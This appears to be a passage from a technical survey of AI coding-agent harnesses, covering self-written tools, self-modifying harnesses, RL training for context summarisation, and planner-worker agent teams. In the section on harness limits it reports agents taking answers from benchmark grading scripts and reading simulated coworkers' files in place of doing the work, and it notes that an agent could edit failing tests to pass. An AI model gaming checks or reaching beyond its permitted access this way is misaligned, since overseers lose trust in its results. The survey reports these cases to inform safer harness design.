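The model runs its scripts through the shell, so adding a tool leaves the prompt cache valid.

Some of the scripts improved on standard commands. The shell command `sed` reports success even when the text it should replace doesn't exist, so an agent may miss a failed edit. One agent wrote an editing tool that printed a warning in this case. Another wrote a search tool that skipped irrelevant folders and showed at most 20 matches, which saved context. A third wrote a reader for MARC, a file format for library records, to inspect the test data for its issue. In the bug hunt, the agent could write a script that lists every data file the program fails to decode, and run it again after each fix.

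Xia and colleagues compared Live-SWE-agent with published results for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives a second set of results for mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Plain harness, as Xia and colleagues report | Live-SWE-agent | Plain harness, as Vals AI measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% |
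| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 76.4% |

Live-SWE-agent scored 3 to 5 points above the published scores with every model, at little extra cost. It showed no gain over the scores from Vals AI with GPT-5, and a gain of only one point with Gemini. The two sets of runs may have used different settings, so neither comparison is exact. *AgentSPEX* (2026), which used Claude Opus models for this benchmark, reports 74.6% for Live-SWE-agent and 76.2% for mini-SWE-agent.

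A smaller test suggests that the reminders did more than the tools. On 50 issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the plain harness, 64% with only the new opening prompt, and 76% with both the prompt and the reminders. The reminders raised the number of tools only from 2.9 to 3.3 per issue. They may have helped by making the model review its progress, but the 12-point gain is only six issues. Weak models can do much worse with this design. GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

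### Tool writing in newer models

An agent with a shell can write scripts without being encouraged to. When the harness in *CUAWright* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a workspace for files, the model saved at least one script in 84.8% of its tasks on OSWorld 2, a computer-use benchmark. It ran only about a quarter of the 776 scripts more than once. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with the plain harness, so special encouragement could raise its score there by at most three percentage points.

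Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Is Bash All You Need?*, testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on simulated office work. In one condition, the agents had only a shell. In another, they also had a folder that persisted between tasks and were encouraged to save reusable tools there.

| Benchmark | Change in score with saved tools | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
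| TheAgentCompany (174 tasks at a software company) | −1.6 points | −3.6 to +0.3 |
| APEX-Agents (480 tasks in banking, consulting and law) | −0.2 points | −2.4 to +2.0 |

The agents created 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks. Saved tools made commands shorter, but on APEX-Agents, tasks in which an agent used one took 63,000 more tokens on average than the same tasks with only the shell. GPT-5.5's calls to saved tools also failed more often than its new commands, largely because the tools rejected the arguments. *Tool-Genesis* (2026) found similar weaknesses when models had to design tools in one attempt. Even strong models often got the interface or the code wrong, and small early defects grew as later steps relied on them.

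Being able to write code made a large difference to agents' scores. Mak and colleagues found that agents with only a shell scored 24.6 points higher on TheAgentCompany than agents with a catalogue of 60 ready-made tools, and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents than agents with a catalogue of 20.

A script also commits the agent to a course of action, because the agent sees intermediate results only if the script shows them. *SEAR* (2026) gave two models the same instructions for controlling a robot arm. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 3,576 lines of tools over five tasks and looked at one image for every seven arm movements. GPT-6 Astra issued each command separately and looked at about one image per movement, which let it notice and correct a mistake in at least 9 of 25 episodes. Astra scored 88.0% this way, and Fable scored 66.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, and each had only one practice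 run, so the comparison illustrates the risk but doesn't show how large it is.

### Changes that outlast the task

ToolSelf's configurations and Live-SWE-agent's scripts disappear when the task ends, so a bad one can spoil only the current task. Permanent changes that an agent makes to its own prompts, code or tools affect every later task. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) bases the distinction on what changes. Compacting the context under fixed rules doesn't revise the harness, but learning reusable procedures or changing the memory policy can.

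A permanent change has to meet a higher standard. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states it as a condition. If *A* is the current agent, *c* a proposed change and *J* the expected reward over all the tasks that users bring, the agent should adopt the change only if

$$J(A \oplus c) > J(A)$$

where *A* ⊕ *c* is the agent with the change. The script that checks encodings in the bug hunt could easily fail this test. It is useful in one repository, but in most others it would be one more tool for the agent to read about and ignore.

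Testing changes on many tasks is expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and test the results on a benchmark, costs about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, according to Xia and colleagues. On 60 issues, it solved 53.3%, while Live-SWE-agent, which needs no such preparation, solved 65.0%. The comparison uses published results, so the agents may not have run on the same model.

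*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its agent can change its tools, written procedures, sub-agents and other components during a task, and keep them for later use. The harness stores every version and checks in isolation that a new component loads before accepting it. The agent can record a decision to keep a component only if it submits test results from that exact version. It can also restore an earlier version, and in one project it did so after finding that a sub-agent's new instructions had never taken effect. The harness's checks confirm that the tests ran, but the agent chooses the tests and judges the results itself.

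With these features switched on, the system solved 600 of 731 tasks on SWE-bench Pro (82.1%), compared with 578 (79.1%) without them. The difference could be due to chance, and without results for individual tasks, it is impossible to tell how many had worse results with the features on. Better tools also don't guarantee a finished job. While developing a video game, the agent cut the time for a brightness measurement from 1,346 to 941 milliseconds, but it never completed the game.

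### Limits a harness can keep

A harness can let an agent change its configuration and still restrict which tools it may use. In ToolSelf, every tool in the agent's toolbox must come from an approved pool. If the toolbox includes a shell, however, this restriction limits what the agent pays attention to more than what it can do. An agent without the search tool could still write a script that downloads web pages, unless the sandbox (the isolated environment where its commands run) blocks network access.

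Mak and colleagues saw agents exploit this kind of freedom during development. Some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts instead of doing the work. Others read the files that defined their simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers then blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworker files.

They recommend a shell where a company can isolate it, and a fixed catalogue of tools where security or compliance rules require one. With a fixed catalogue, an agent can still write programs if they act only through approved tools. Writing programs this way used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time, but agents scored 21.2 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points lower on APEX-Agents than they did with a shell.

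Budgets limit how much an agent can do to improve itself. ToolSelf allows 200 steps and 30 reconfigurations per task, and only 1.9% of GAIA runs reached the reconfiguration limit. Live-SWE-agent stops after 250 steps or $3. Zhang and colleagues count everything against the original task's budget, including failed tools, tests and the work of sub-agents. Otherwise a tool that saves a few seconds could look like a success even if it had used up most of the budget.

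The harness can also prevent the agent from changing some text. ToolSelf repeats the original task in every stage, so a badly chosen sub-goal can't replace it. But a rule that the agent discovers during the task is kept only if the model copies it into the next stage. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system in which the agent may rewrite all the code that runs it, including its system prompt. Even in this system, a fixed outer layer calls the model, executes its commands and records the run.

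An instruction is weaker than a restriction that the harness enforces. Live-SWE-agent's prompt forbids changes to the tests, but the agent could still make them through its shell. In the bug hunt, a developer could let the agent choose its own sub-goals and write scripts but make the test files read-only, so that the agent can't edit the failing test to make it pass.

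## Training models to work across their own summaries

A summary or configuration that an agent writes partway through a task determines what it can see from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives models little practice at writing such text, because each attempt is a single growing context that ends when the window is full. Several developers now include compaction in training, so models practise writing summaries, working from them and sometimes choosing when to write them.

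### One reward for several contexts

Suppose the agent in the bug hunt makes 150 calls during training, and the harness compacts its context after calls 60 and 120. This splits the attempt into three linked contexts, called segments.

| Segment | Context at the start | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | Calls 1 to 60, then summary 1 |
| 2 | The task and summary 1 | Calls 61 to 120, then summary 2 |
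| 3 | The task and summary 2 | Calls 121 to 150 and the final fix |

The tests run only after call 150. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, and nothing grades the summaries separately. The simplest solution is to give every token in all three segments the same credit. GRPO then makes both summaries and the tool calls more likely after a successful attempt and less likely after a failed one.

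Lu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*, derived the formula behind this approach. If *J* is the expected reward and *s<sub>i</sub>* the summary at the end of segment *i*, training should change the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{i=1}^{3}\; \sum_{t \in \text{segment } i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid q,\, s_{i-1},\, h_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

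Here *h<sub>i,t</sub>* is the part of segment *i* before step *t*, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is empty. The last output *a<sub>t</sub>* in segments 1 and 2 is the summary. Existing training software can therefore treat each segment as a separate short attempt and add up the results.

The formula is correct on average, but the result of a single attempt is weak evidence of a summary's quality. Suppose that leaving the encoding warning out of summary 1 lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. If four attempts keep the warning and four omit it, the first group will average 0.4 more successes, but chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 1.4. Training therefore needs many such groups to detect the effect, and it rewards some bad summaries and punishes some good ones. ToolSelf's training relies on the same averaging.

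Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SuffiCE* that a failure alone doesn't show whether the summary left something out or the agent made a bad decision. A model that starts out weak at summarising may therefore struggle to improve, which they call the cold-start problem.

### Composer

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses the shared reward to train its own model, Composer. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, described the process in March 2026:

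1. Composer works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness adds a request that is little longer than "Please summarize the conversation".
3. Composer thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. It continues from a new context, which holds the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

The final reward applies to every token in the chain. Composer can learn what to keep and how to work from what it kept, but it can't learn when to compact because the trigger is fixed.

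Cursor compared Composer's own summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt, which was thousands of tokens long and listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to preserve. The tuned prompt produced contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens, while Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000. With compaction triggers at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, Composer's summaries also halved what Cassano and Rush call the error from compaction on CursorBench, the company's private benchmark.

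Halving the error could be a large or small improvement. If compaction with the tuned prompt lowered a score by four points, Composer's summaries would recover two. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the claim, but its results don't include separate scores for summarising. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2%, but Composer 1.5 already summarised its own context, so introducing the technique can't explain the difference.

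An early version of the model, for example, took 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor. Along the way, it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000. The summary covered the user's goal, the files the model had changed, the errors it had fixed, and the remaining fault, which was that the program stopped in its abort routine before drawing a frame. It also listed specific things to check next.

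### SUPO

MEM1, an earlier method for question answering and web navigation, trains a model to keep a memory of constant size and merge each new result into it. Lu and colleagues point out that MEM1's training still joins the whole attempt into one long sequence, masking the text the model couldn't see at each step. It is therefore unclear whether the training can go beyond the context window. Their method, SUPO (summarisation-augmented policy optimisation), instead trains on each segment separately. The harness triggers a summary when the context reaches 95% of its limit.

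SUPO calculates advantages by comparing whole attempts, however many segments each one has. Suppose one attempt succeeds after three segments and another fails in its first. The mean reward over attempts is 0.5, and the success has an advantage of +1. If the mean were taken over segments instead, the success would count three times, the mean would rise to 0.75, and the advantage would fall to +0.58. On BrowseComp-Plus, SUPO scored 53% when averaging over attempts and 49% when averaging over segments.

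SUPO also ignores attempts that run out of steps or summaries before giving an answer. These would otherwise count as failures, and the model could learn to avoid long attempts even when its summaries were good. Without this rule, the BrowseComp-Plus score was 44%. Cursor saw no benefit from a similar rule in small tests and leaves it out, noting that few of Composer's attempts reach the limit.

The later version of the work, *Beyond the Context Window*, adds a coding test.

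| Test | GRPO, one context | SUPO, several contexts | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym (problems solved by calling functions) | 44.5%, 32,000 tokens | 47.7%, up to 8 × 4,000 | 52.1 → 54.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0%, 64,000 tokens | 53.0%, up to 3 × 64,000 | 6.7 → 19.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0%, 32,000 tokens | 55.0%, up to 10 × 32,000 | 27.8 → 74.9 |

CodeGym was the only test where both agents had the same total allowance, and SUPO led there by about four of 128 problems. The larger gains came from agents that could work three or ten times as long as their baselines. Sun and colleagues compared agents built on the same coding model, and a ReAct agent trained with a 327,000-token window solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Training with summaries came close to matching that long-window agent but didn't beat it.

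The model's learned skills carried over to longer attempts. When Lu and colleagues allowed it more summaries than in training, its BrowseComp-Plus score rose to 60.0%.

The summaries also became more precise. In one CodeGym problem, the agent had to compare students' heights pair by pair and count certain pairs. Before training, its summary gave the count so far and a reminder to compare the remaining pairs, but didn't identify them. After training, the agent recorded the last pair it had compared and the next one to try.

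### CompactionRL

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shared advantage with a separate estimate for each token. It trains a second model, called a critic, to predict from the current context how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the critic predicts a 30% chance of success for the bug hunt at call 60 and the fix passes, summary 1 gets credit of roughly 0.7, before any discount for distance. If the critic had predicted 90%, the credit would be about 0.1. The critic also allows training on one attempt per task, so the software doesn't have to wait for the slowest of eight.

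Training each segment separately would make the final reward appear at the end of every segment, as though the tests ran immediately after summary 1. Li, Hou and colleagues correct for this by discounting the credit:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

*A*<sup>loc</sup> is the credit for token *i* calculated within segment *s*, *N*<sub>&gt;*s*</sub> is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ is slightly below 1. If each later token reduces credit by one part in 75,000 and the model writes 30,000 tokens after summary 1, the summary keeps about 67% of its credit. The calculation is approximate because an exact one would prevent the software from processing segments in parallel.

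CompactionRL weights every token equally. It treats each summary as its own segment, so weighting segments equally would make a short summary count as much as a long stretch of work and would give more influence to attempts with many compactions.

The researchers trained two GLM models on software issues, then tested them on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0. During the tests, every agent in this table compacted its context when the context reached a threshold length.

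| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, but no training on summary tokens | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

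The third row shows results from training the model only to continue from its summaries, not to write them. This accounts for most of the gain on SWE-bench, and training the model to write summaries as well adds less than two points. On Terminal-Bench, almost all the gain comes from training it to write them. This fits Satish and colleagues' suggestion that agents can recover lost code more easily than lost command output. The Terminal-Bench gains amount to about seven tasks for the smaller model and four for the larger one.

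Removing the equal weighting of tokens lowered GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench score to 60.0%, about the same as without training. Removing the distance correction lowered it to 63.0%. A version of SUPO trained on the same tasks with slightly more computing time scored 61.8%.

In another test, changing only the model that wrote the summaries affected the results. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries written by the stronger Qwen3.5-27B.

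CompactionRL's summaries grew longer during training, whereas Composer's are short. This may be partly because Cursor penalises long attempts. CompactionRL does not, so extra detail reduces the reward only if it lowers the success rate. Li, Hou and colleagues have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, but do not report its effect separately.

### FoldAct's objection

Shao, Miao and colleagues argue in FoldAct that ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuited to summaries. Tool results come from outside the model, but the model writes the summaries itself, so each training update also changes the contexts in which it will later have to act. The researchers warn that if an update makes the summaries slightly worse, the agent fails more often, and training on those failures can make the summaries worse still.

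The objection is weaker in theory than it sounds, because changes in a model's behaviour change the situations it encounters in all reinforcement learning, and Lu and colleagues' formula already treats a summary as one of the model's actions. The practical danger is that a small change to a summary can alter every step that follows it.

Shao and colleagues propose three remedies:

1. **Separate losses.** If summaries make up 10% of the model's output, they get only about 10% of the training signal when all tokens count equally. FoldAct calculates the signal for summaries separately. A summary earns an extra 0.2 if the agent used it and succeeded, and loses 0.2 if the model wrote it when there was nothing to summarise.
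2. **A consistency loss.** The software stores the full history and compares the probabilities the model gives its tokens with the summary and with the history. Training reduces the difference.
3. **Selective training.** Each turn can have a different context, which makes training slow, so FoldAct trains on a random half of the turns.

The consistency loss kept training stable for a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model began to produce long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. Adding the loss raised exact-match scores from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA but barely changed them on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Comparing against the full history also increased the time per training step from 98 seconds to 934.

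Training can avoid collapse without a consistency loss. Li, Hou and colleagues trained without one for 100 and 180 steps, and got similar scores when they repeated the training with two random seeds. Their results also conflict with FoldAct's first remedy, since they did best when every token counted equally. FoldAct never tests its separate losses on their own, so it is unclear whether they help.

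### Scoring the summary directly

Two methods from November 2026 turn the comparison with the full history into a reward for the summary itself. In SuffiCE, the model writes a summary when the context reaches the limit, but the harness holds it back while the agent takes several more steps with its full history. The software then calculates how likely those steps would have been with the summary instead. If σ is the text the model wrote in those steps, *H* the full context and *H*′ the context with summary *z*, the reward is

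$$R_z = \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid H') - \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid H)$$

Suppose the agent in the bug hunt has a 50% chance of opening the text-decoding code when it has its full history, and it opens that code. With a summary that mentions the encoding warning, the chance would have been 40%, and with one that omits the warning, it would have been 1%. Counting that step alone, the rewards for the two summaries are about −0.2 and −3.9. The rewards differ immediately, even if every attempt at the task fails. A length penalty stops the model from getting a perfect score by copying its whole history into the summary.

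Xue and colleagues tested two small models on text-based household, shopping and science tasks and report gains of 2.6 to 7.3 points over ordinary GRPO with compaction. Each training step took 5.7% longer.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) lets the agent continue from the summary, then checks how likely its steps would have been with the full history. It penalises a summary that leads the agent to do something it wouldn't have done with the full history, such as testing the parser again. It also uses the full-history probabilities to train the steps after the summary. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training on the final reward alone.

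Both methods treat the agent's behaviour with its full history as the standard to match, but a cluttered history can mislead the agent. If the agent is fixated on the parser at call 60, a summary that preserves the fixation earns a high score. Both methods also keep the final reward, but it can correct this only over many attempts. SuffiCE also scores a summary over just the next few steps, so the summary gets no direct credit for a detail that becomes useful 40 calls later.

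*ECHO* keeps selected turns from the history instead of writing a summary. According to *Self-Credit* (2026), ECHO gives extra credit to the turns that the model selected in successful attempts.

### AutoCompact

The harness sets the trigger in Composer, SUPO, CompactionRL, SuffiCE and RECAP. *AutoCompact*, from October 2026, trains a coding agent to choose the moment as well. The agent has a `compact` action that replaces earlier history with a summary of its findings, the state of the code and the remaining steps. The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used this action before it had to, even with rules in its prompt, so the researchers started with corrected examples:

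1. The base model works on a software task, and GPT-5.5-Codex acts as a judge of each proposed step.
2. The judge checks whether this is a good moment to compact, whether a summary is accurate and complete, and whether the first steps after a compaction follow from it.
3. If a step is flawed, the judge writes a better one, and the harness carries that out instead.
4. The model continues from the corrected history.

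At call 30 of the bug hunt, the judge might replace another search of the parser with a call to `compact`, then add the encoding warning to the summary. If the agent reopened the parser at call 31, the judge would redirect it to the decoding code. The judge has only the history so far, unlike ACM's teacher, which has the correct answers.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,052 of these attempts, then trained it with GRPO on final success alone.

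| Qwen3-Coder-30B agent | Context | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 256,000 | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Compacts at a threshold | 16,000 | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | 16,000 | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact | 256,000 | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| AutoCompact, after fine-tuning | 256,000 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, after both stages | 256,000 | 39.6% | 24.5% |

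No attempt in the 256,000-token test reached the limit that forces compaction, so the model initiated every compaction itself. In a second test, the harness forced both AutoCompact and the base model to compact at 16,000 tokens. AutoCompact, which could also compact earlier, solved more tasks than the base model at every spending limit from $0.10 to $4.00 per task. AutoCompact's 6.9-point lead over CompactionRL in the table is a poor measure of how much choosing when to compact helps, because CompactionRL had a much smaller context.

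Reinforcement learning produced 7.4 of the 9.2 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, but it trained the model in ordinary coding as well as compaction. The researchers did not train an agent the same way without the `compact` action, but they did run the finished model with its `compact` calls ignored. With a limit of $4.00 per task, this lowered the result by only 1.9 points, so most of the improvement at that budget came from other things the model had learned. With a limit of $0.10, ignoring the calls lowered it by 19.9 points. Compaction therefore mainly helped the agent finish tasks more cheaply.

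The base model's score is also low for Qwen3-Coder-30B. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the model solved 51.6% of the same benchmark when run as a ReAct agent. AutoCompact's training may therefore have partly taught the model to use an unfamiliar harness.

The model's use of compaction did improve. It compacted voluntarily in 44.3% of tasks after fine-tuning and in 58.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of summaries without a clear next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. A summary can contain the right information but the wrong next step. In one task, the fine-tuned model recorded an unresolved syntax error in its summary and then proposed finishing, and its code failed with that error. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary for the same task included a plan to check the fix before submission, and the fix passed.

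### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". OpenAI reports that the model worked for more than 24 hours on some internal tasks.

The announcement doesn't describe the reward, the form of the summaries or how training assigns credit to them. Its results also don't isolate the effect of compaction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but the Max model used a higher reasoning setting, and both models ran with compaction on.

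The behaviour of newer models gives only indirect evidence about their training. In Busch and colleagues' mixed sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol cost less in Codex than when it managed its own context. Training on Codex's own compaction could explain this, but the two harnesses also differ in many other ways. Codex can also have a dedicated OpenAI service write the summary, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the skill belongs to the working model.

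### What carries over to other tasks

| System | Who chooses when | Training signal | Evidence beyond the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Harness | Final reward on every token | Public coding benchmarks, with no separate result for summaries |
| SUPO | Harness | Final reward on every token | New problems of the same kinds, and more summaries than in training |
| CompactionRL | Harness | Final reward, adjusted by a critic | Trained on software issues, with gains on Terminal-Bench |
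| FoldAct | Model | Final reward, summary rewards and consistency with the full history | Several search benchmarks |
| AutoCompact | Model | A judge's corrections, then the final reward | Two further coding benchmarks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Harness | Not given in the announcement | Coding benchmarks, with no separate result for compaction |

All the systems whose training method is known train both the summary and the agent's steps after it. AutoCompact is the only one in the table where a judge corrects those steps directly. FoldGRPO similarly penalises work in a branch that falls outside the sub-task.

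CompactionRL has the clearest evidence of transfer because its tests include Terminal-Bench, which covers many command-line jobs besides repairing software. After training with an 80,000-token window, GLM-4.5-Air still solved 63.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with a 32,000-token window. With a 160,000-token window and no summarising, it solved 61.8%, compared with 64.0% for a model trained in that setting.

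None of SUPO, CompactionRL, FoldAct and AutoCompact shows whether training a model to summarise its coding work also improves its summaries of web research. They also test each trained model in only one harness. Another harness may use a different summary prompt, trigger summarisation at a different point and retain different messages, so a model that has learned to write 1,000-token summaries for one harness could leave out information that the other doesn't restore.

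## Giving the management to another model

To train an agent to write its own summaries, a developer needs access to the model's parameters, which the makers of most leading models don't provide. A second model can make some of the decisions instead, either as a planner that assigns work to other agents or as a companion that manages a single agent's memory.

### Planners and workers

In *Magentic-One* (2024), a lead model called the Orchestrator directs four agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The system roughly matched the leading systems of its time on three benchmarks. *AgentX* (2025) and *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describe how it works:

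1. The Orchestrator writes a fact sheet. It lists the facts given in the task, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses.
2. It reads short descriptions of the agents and writes a plan. Every agent receives the fact sheet and the plan.
3. The Orchestrator gives the next sub-task to one agent.
4. That agent uses its tools and passes on its reflections on the results, leaving out the rest of its context.
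5. The Orchestrator reviews progress and adjusts the plan. If the team gets nowhere for several rounds in a row, it considers what went wrong and writes a new plan.
6. When the plan is complete, it makes one more model call to write the answer.

For step 5, the Orchestrator keeps a progress ledger. In the related system *Magentic-UI* (2025), the Orchestrator rewrites the ledger every round, and the entries determine which agent works next and whether to replan.

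The Orchestrator therefore makes all the planning decisions, and each agent decides only how to use its tools. Errors can enter wherever one model relies on information from another. In the bug hunt, the fact sheet might include a guess that the file parser is at fault, and every agent would then receive that guess. The agent that sees the encoding warning at call 12 might report only that the parser's tests passed, so the Orchestrator would have to plan without the warning.

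Newer planners give their workers more specific information. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator for a sub-task receives the original task, the sub-task's objective and summaries of the results the sub-task depends on. If the workers' reports conflict, it can send another worker to check. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the planner creates workers as it needs them and chooses each one's instructions, context, tools and model.

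### Letting workers ask for changes

A planner that hears from a worker only when it finishes will often react too late. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, express this as a limit. Suppose an assignment stops fitting the task at a random point, and a worker needs at least *H*<sub>min</sub> steps to do coherent work. The chance that the planner steps in within δ steps is then

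$$\Pr(\text{delay} \leq \delta) \leq \min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{H_{\min}}\right)$$

If checking the parser takes a worker at least 30 calls, the planner has at most a 10% chance of correcting a bad assignment within three calls.

In the POrchestra system, the worker can pause at any step and send the planner a message with its status, a request and the tool output that supports the request. The planner can then change the worker's goal, context, tools or budget, or stop the worker. The worker keeps its own history and continues from where it paused. In the bug hunt, the worker could quote the encoding warning from call 12 and ask for permission to look beyond the parser.

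Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified and GAIA2. GAIA2 simulates a digital assistant's work and includes events that change the task, such as a reply to an email. In these results, Gemini-3-Flash was both planner and worker.

| System | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one agent | 69.1% | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Mini-SWE, one coding agent | 75.2% | 29.7% | 75.0% |
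| AutoAgents, team fixed in advance | 57.6% | 18.8% | 67.0% |
| AOrchestra, new workers during the task | 76.4% | 39.8% | 76.0% |
| POrchestra | 78.2% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

POrchestra beat the better of the two single agents by 3.0 points on GAIA, 7.0 on GAIA2 and 2.0 on SWE-bench Verified. The GAIA2 percentages imply a test of 128 tasks, so the 7.0-point lead is nine tasks. The other two teams scored below plain ReAct on GAIA2.

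The paper's main result is a larger gain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the worker, POrchestra scored 55.5% on GAIA2, compared with 44.5% for ReAct, and cost 36% less per task. Feng and colleagues credit the saving partly to the workers' short contexts, since GAIA2 has many tools with long outputs. However, Gemini-3-Flash was still the planner, so some of the 11-point gain may come from adding a slightly stronger model.

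Another test took tools away from workers at random. Workers that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. Having the planner check in at fixed intervals worked less well on GAIA2. Frequent checks helped when the task's requirements changed but interrupted the workers on other tasks.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents usually process more tokens than one agent does, which could explain their better results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required several linked facts, and no agent had tools. These are average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

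| Thinking tokens | One agent | Planner, workers in sequence | Planner, workers in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

Apart from the smallest budget, which left too little room for useful reasoning, the single agent did best on average.

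Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents write from it. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M)$$

A message *M* can't contain more information about the answer than the context *C* it came from, so an agent that makes perfect use of *C* will do at least as well as one that sees only *M*.

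Real models use their context imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the planner with workers in sequence outperformed the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better. A long agent history is probably more like the second case, although it also contains false leads. The argument also assumes that every message comes from a context the single agent already has. A worker that opens a new file gets information that was in no agent's context, so the inequality has little bearing on teams that divide up the reading.

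On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right alone but wrong as a team 124 times, and the reverse happened 72 times. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The largest improvement was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70.0%.

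A central coordinator also limited the spread of mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured errors multiplying 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4 times in teams where a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent already scored above 45%. POrchestra's gains on GAIA don't fit this pattern, but Feng and colleagues didn't hold the budget constant. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% figure is a rough guide at best.

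A bug hunt looks more like the planning game than the financial analysis, because what the agent learns about the parser determines where it should look next. A planner would be more useful for fixing the same encoding fault in 20 unrelated programs.

### A companion that gives reminders

A companion leaves the task with one agent. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, designed one for cases where a fact is still in the record but no longer affects what the agent does. Their Proactive Memory Agent works in two phases:

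1. It reads the task, the latest eight messages and its own memory bank, then updates the bank. The bank holds facts about the task, a list of what the agent has tried, and private notes on progress that the working agent never sees.
2. It either writes a short reminder for the agent's next call or stays silent.

In the main tests, the companion did this at every step. In the bug hunt, it could save the encoding warning at call 12 and bring it up at call 30, after the agent had ruled out the parser. Eight messages cover only about four calls, so if the companion doesn't save the warning by about call 16, it can't recover it later.

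Claude Opus 4.6 was the companion in all the tests below. τ²-Bench consists of customer-service conversations with rules that the agent must follow.

| Working agent | Benchmark | Alone | With companion |
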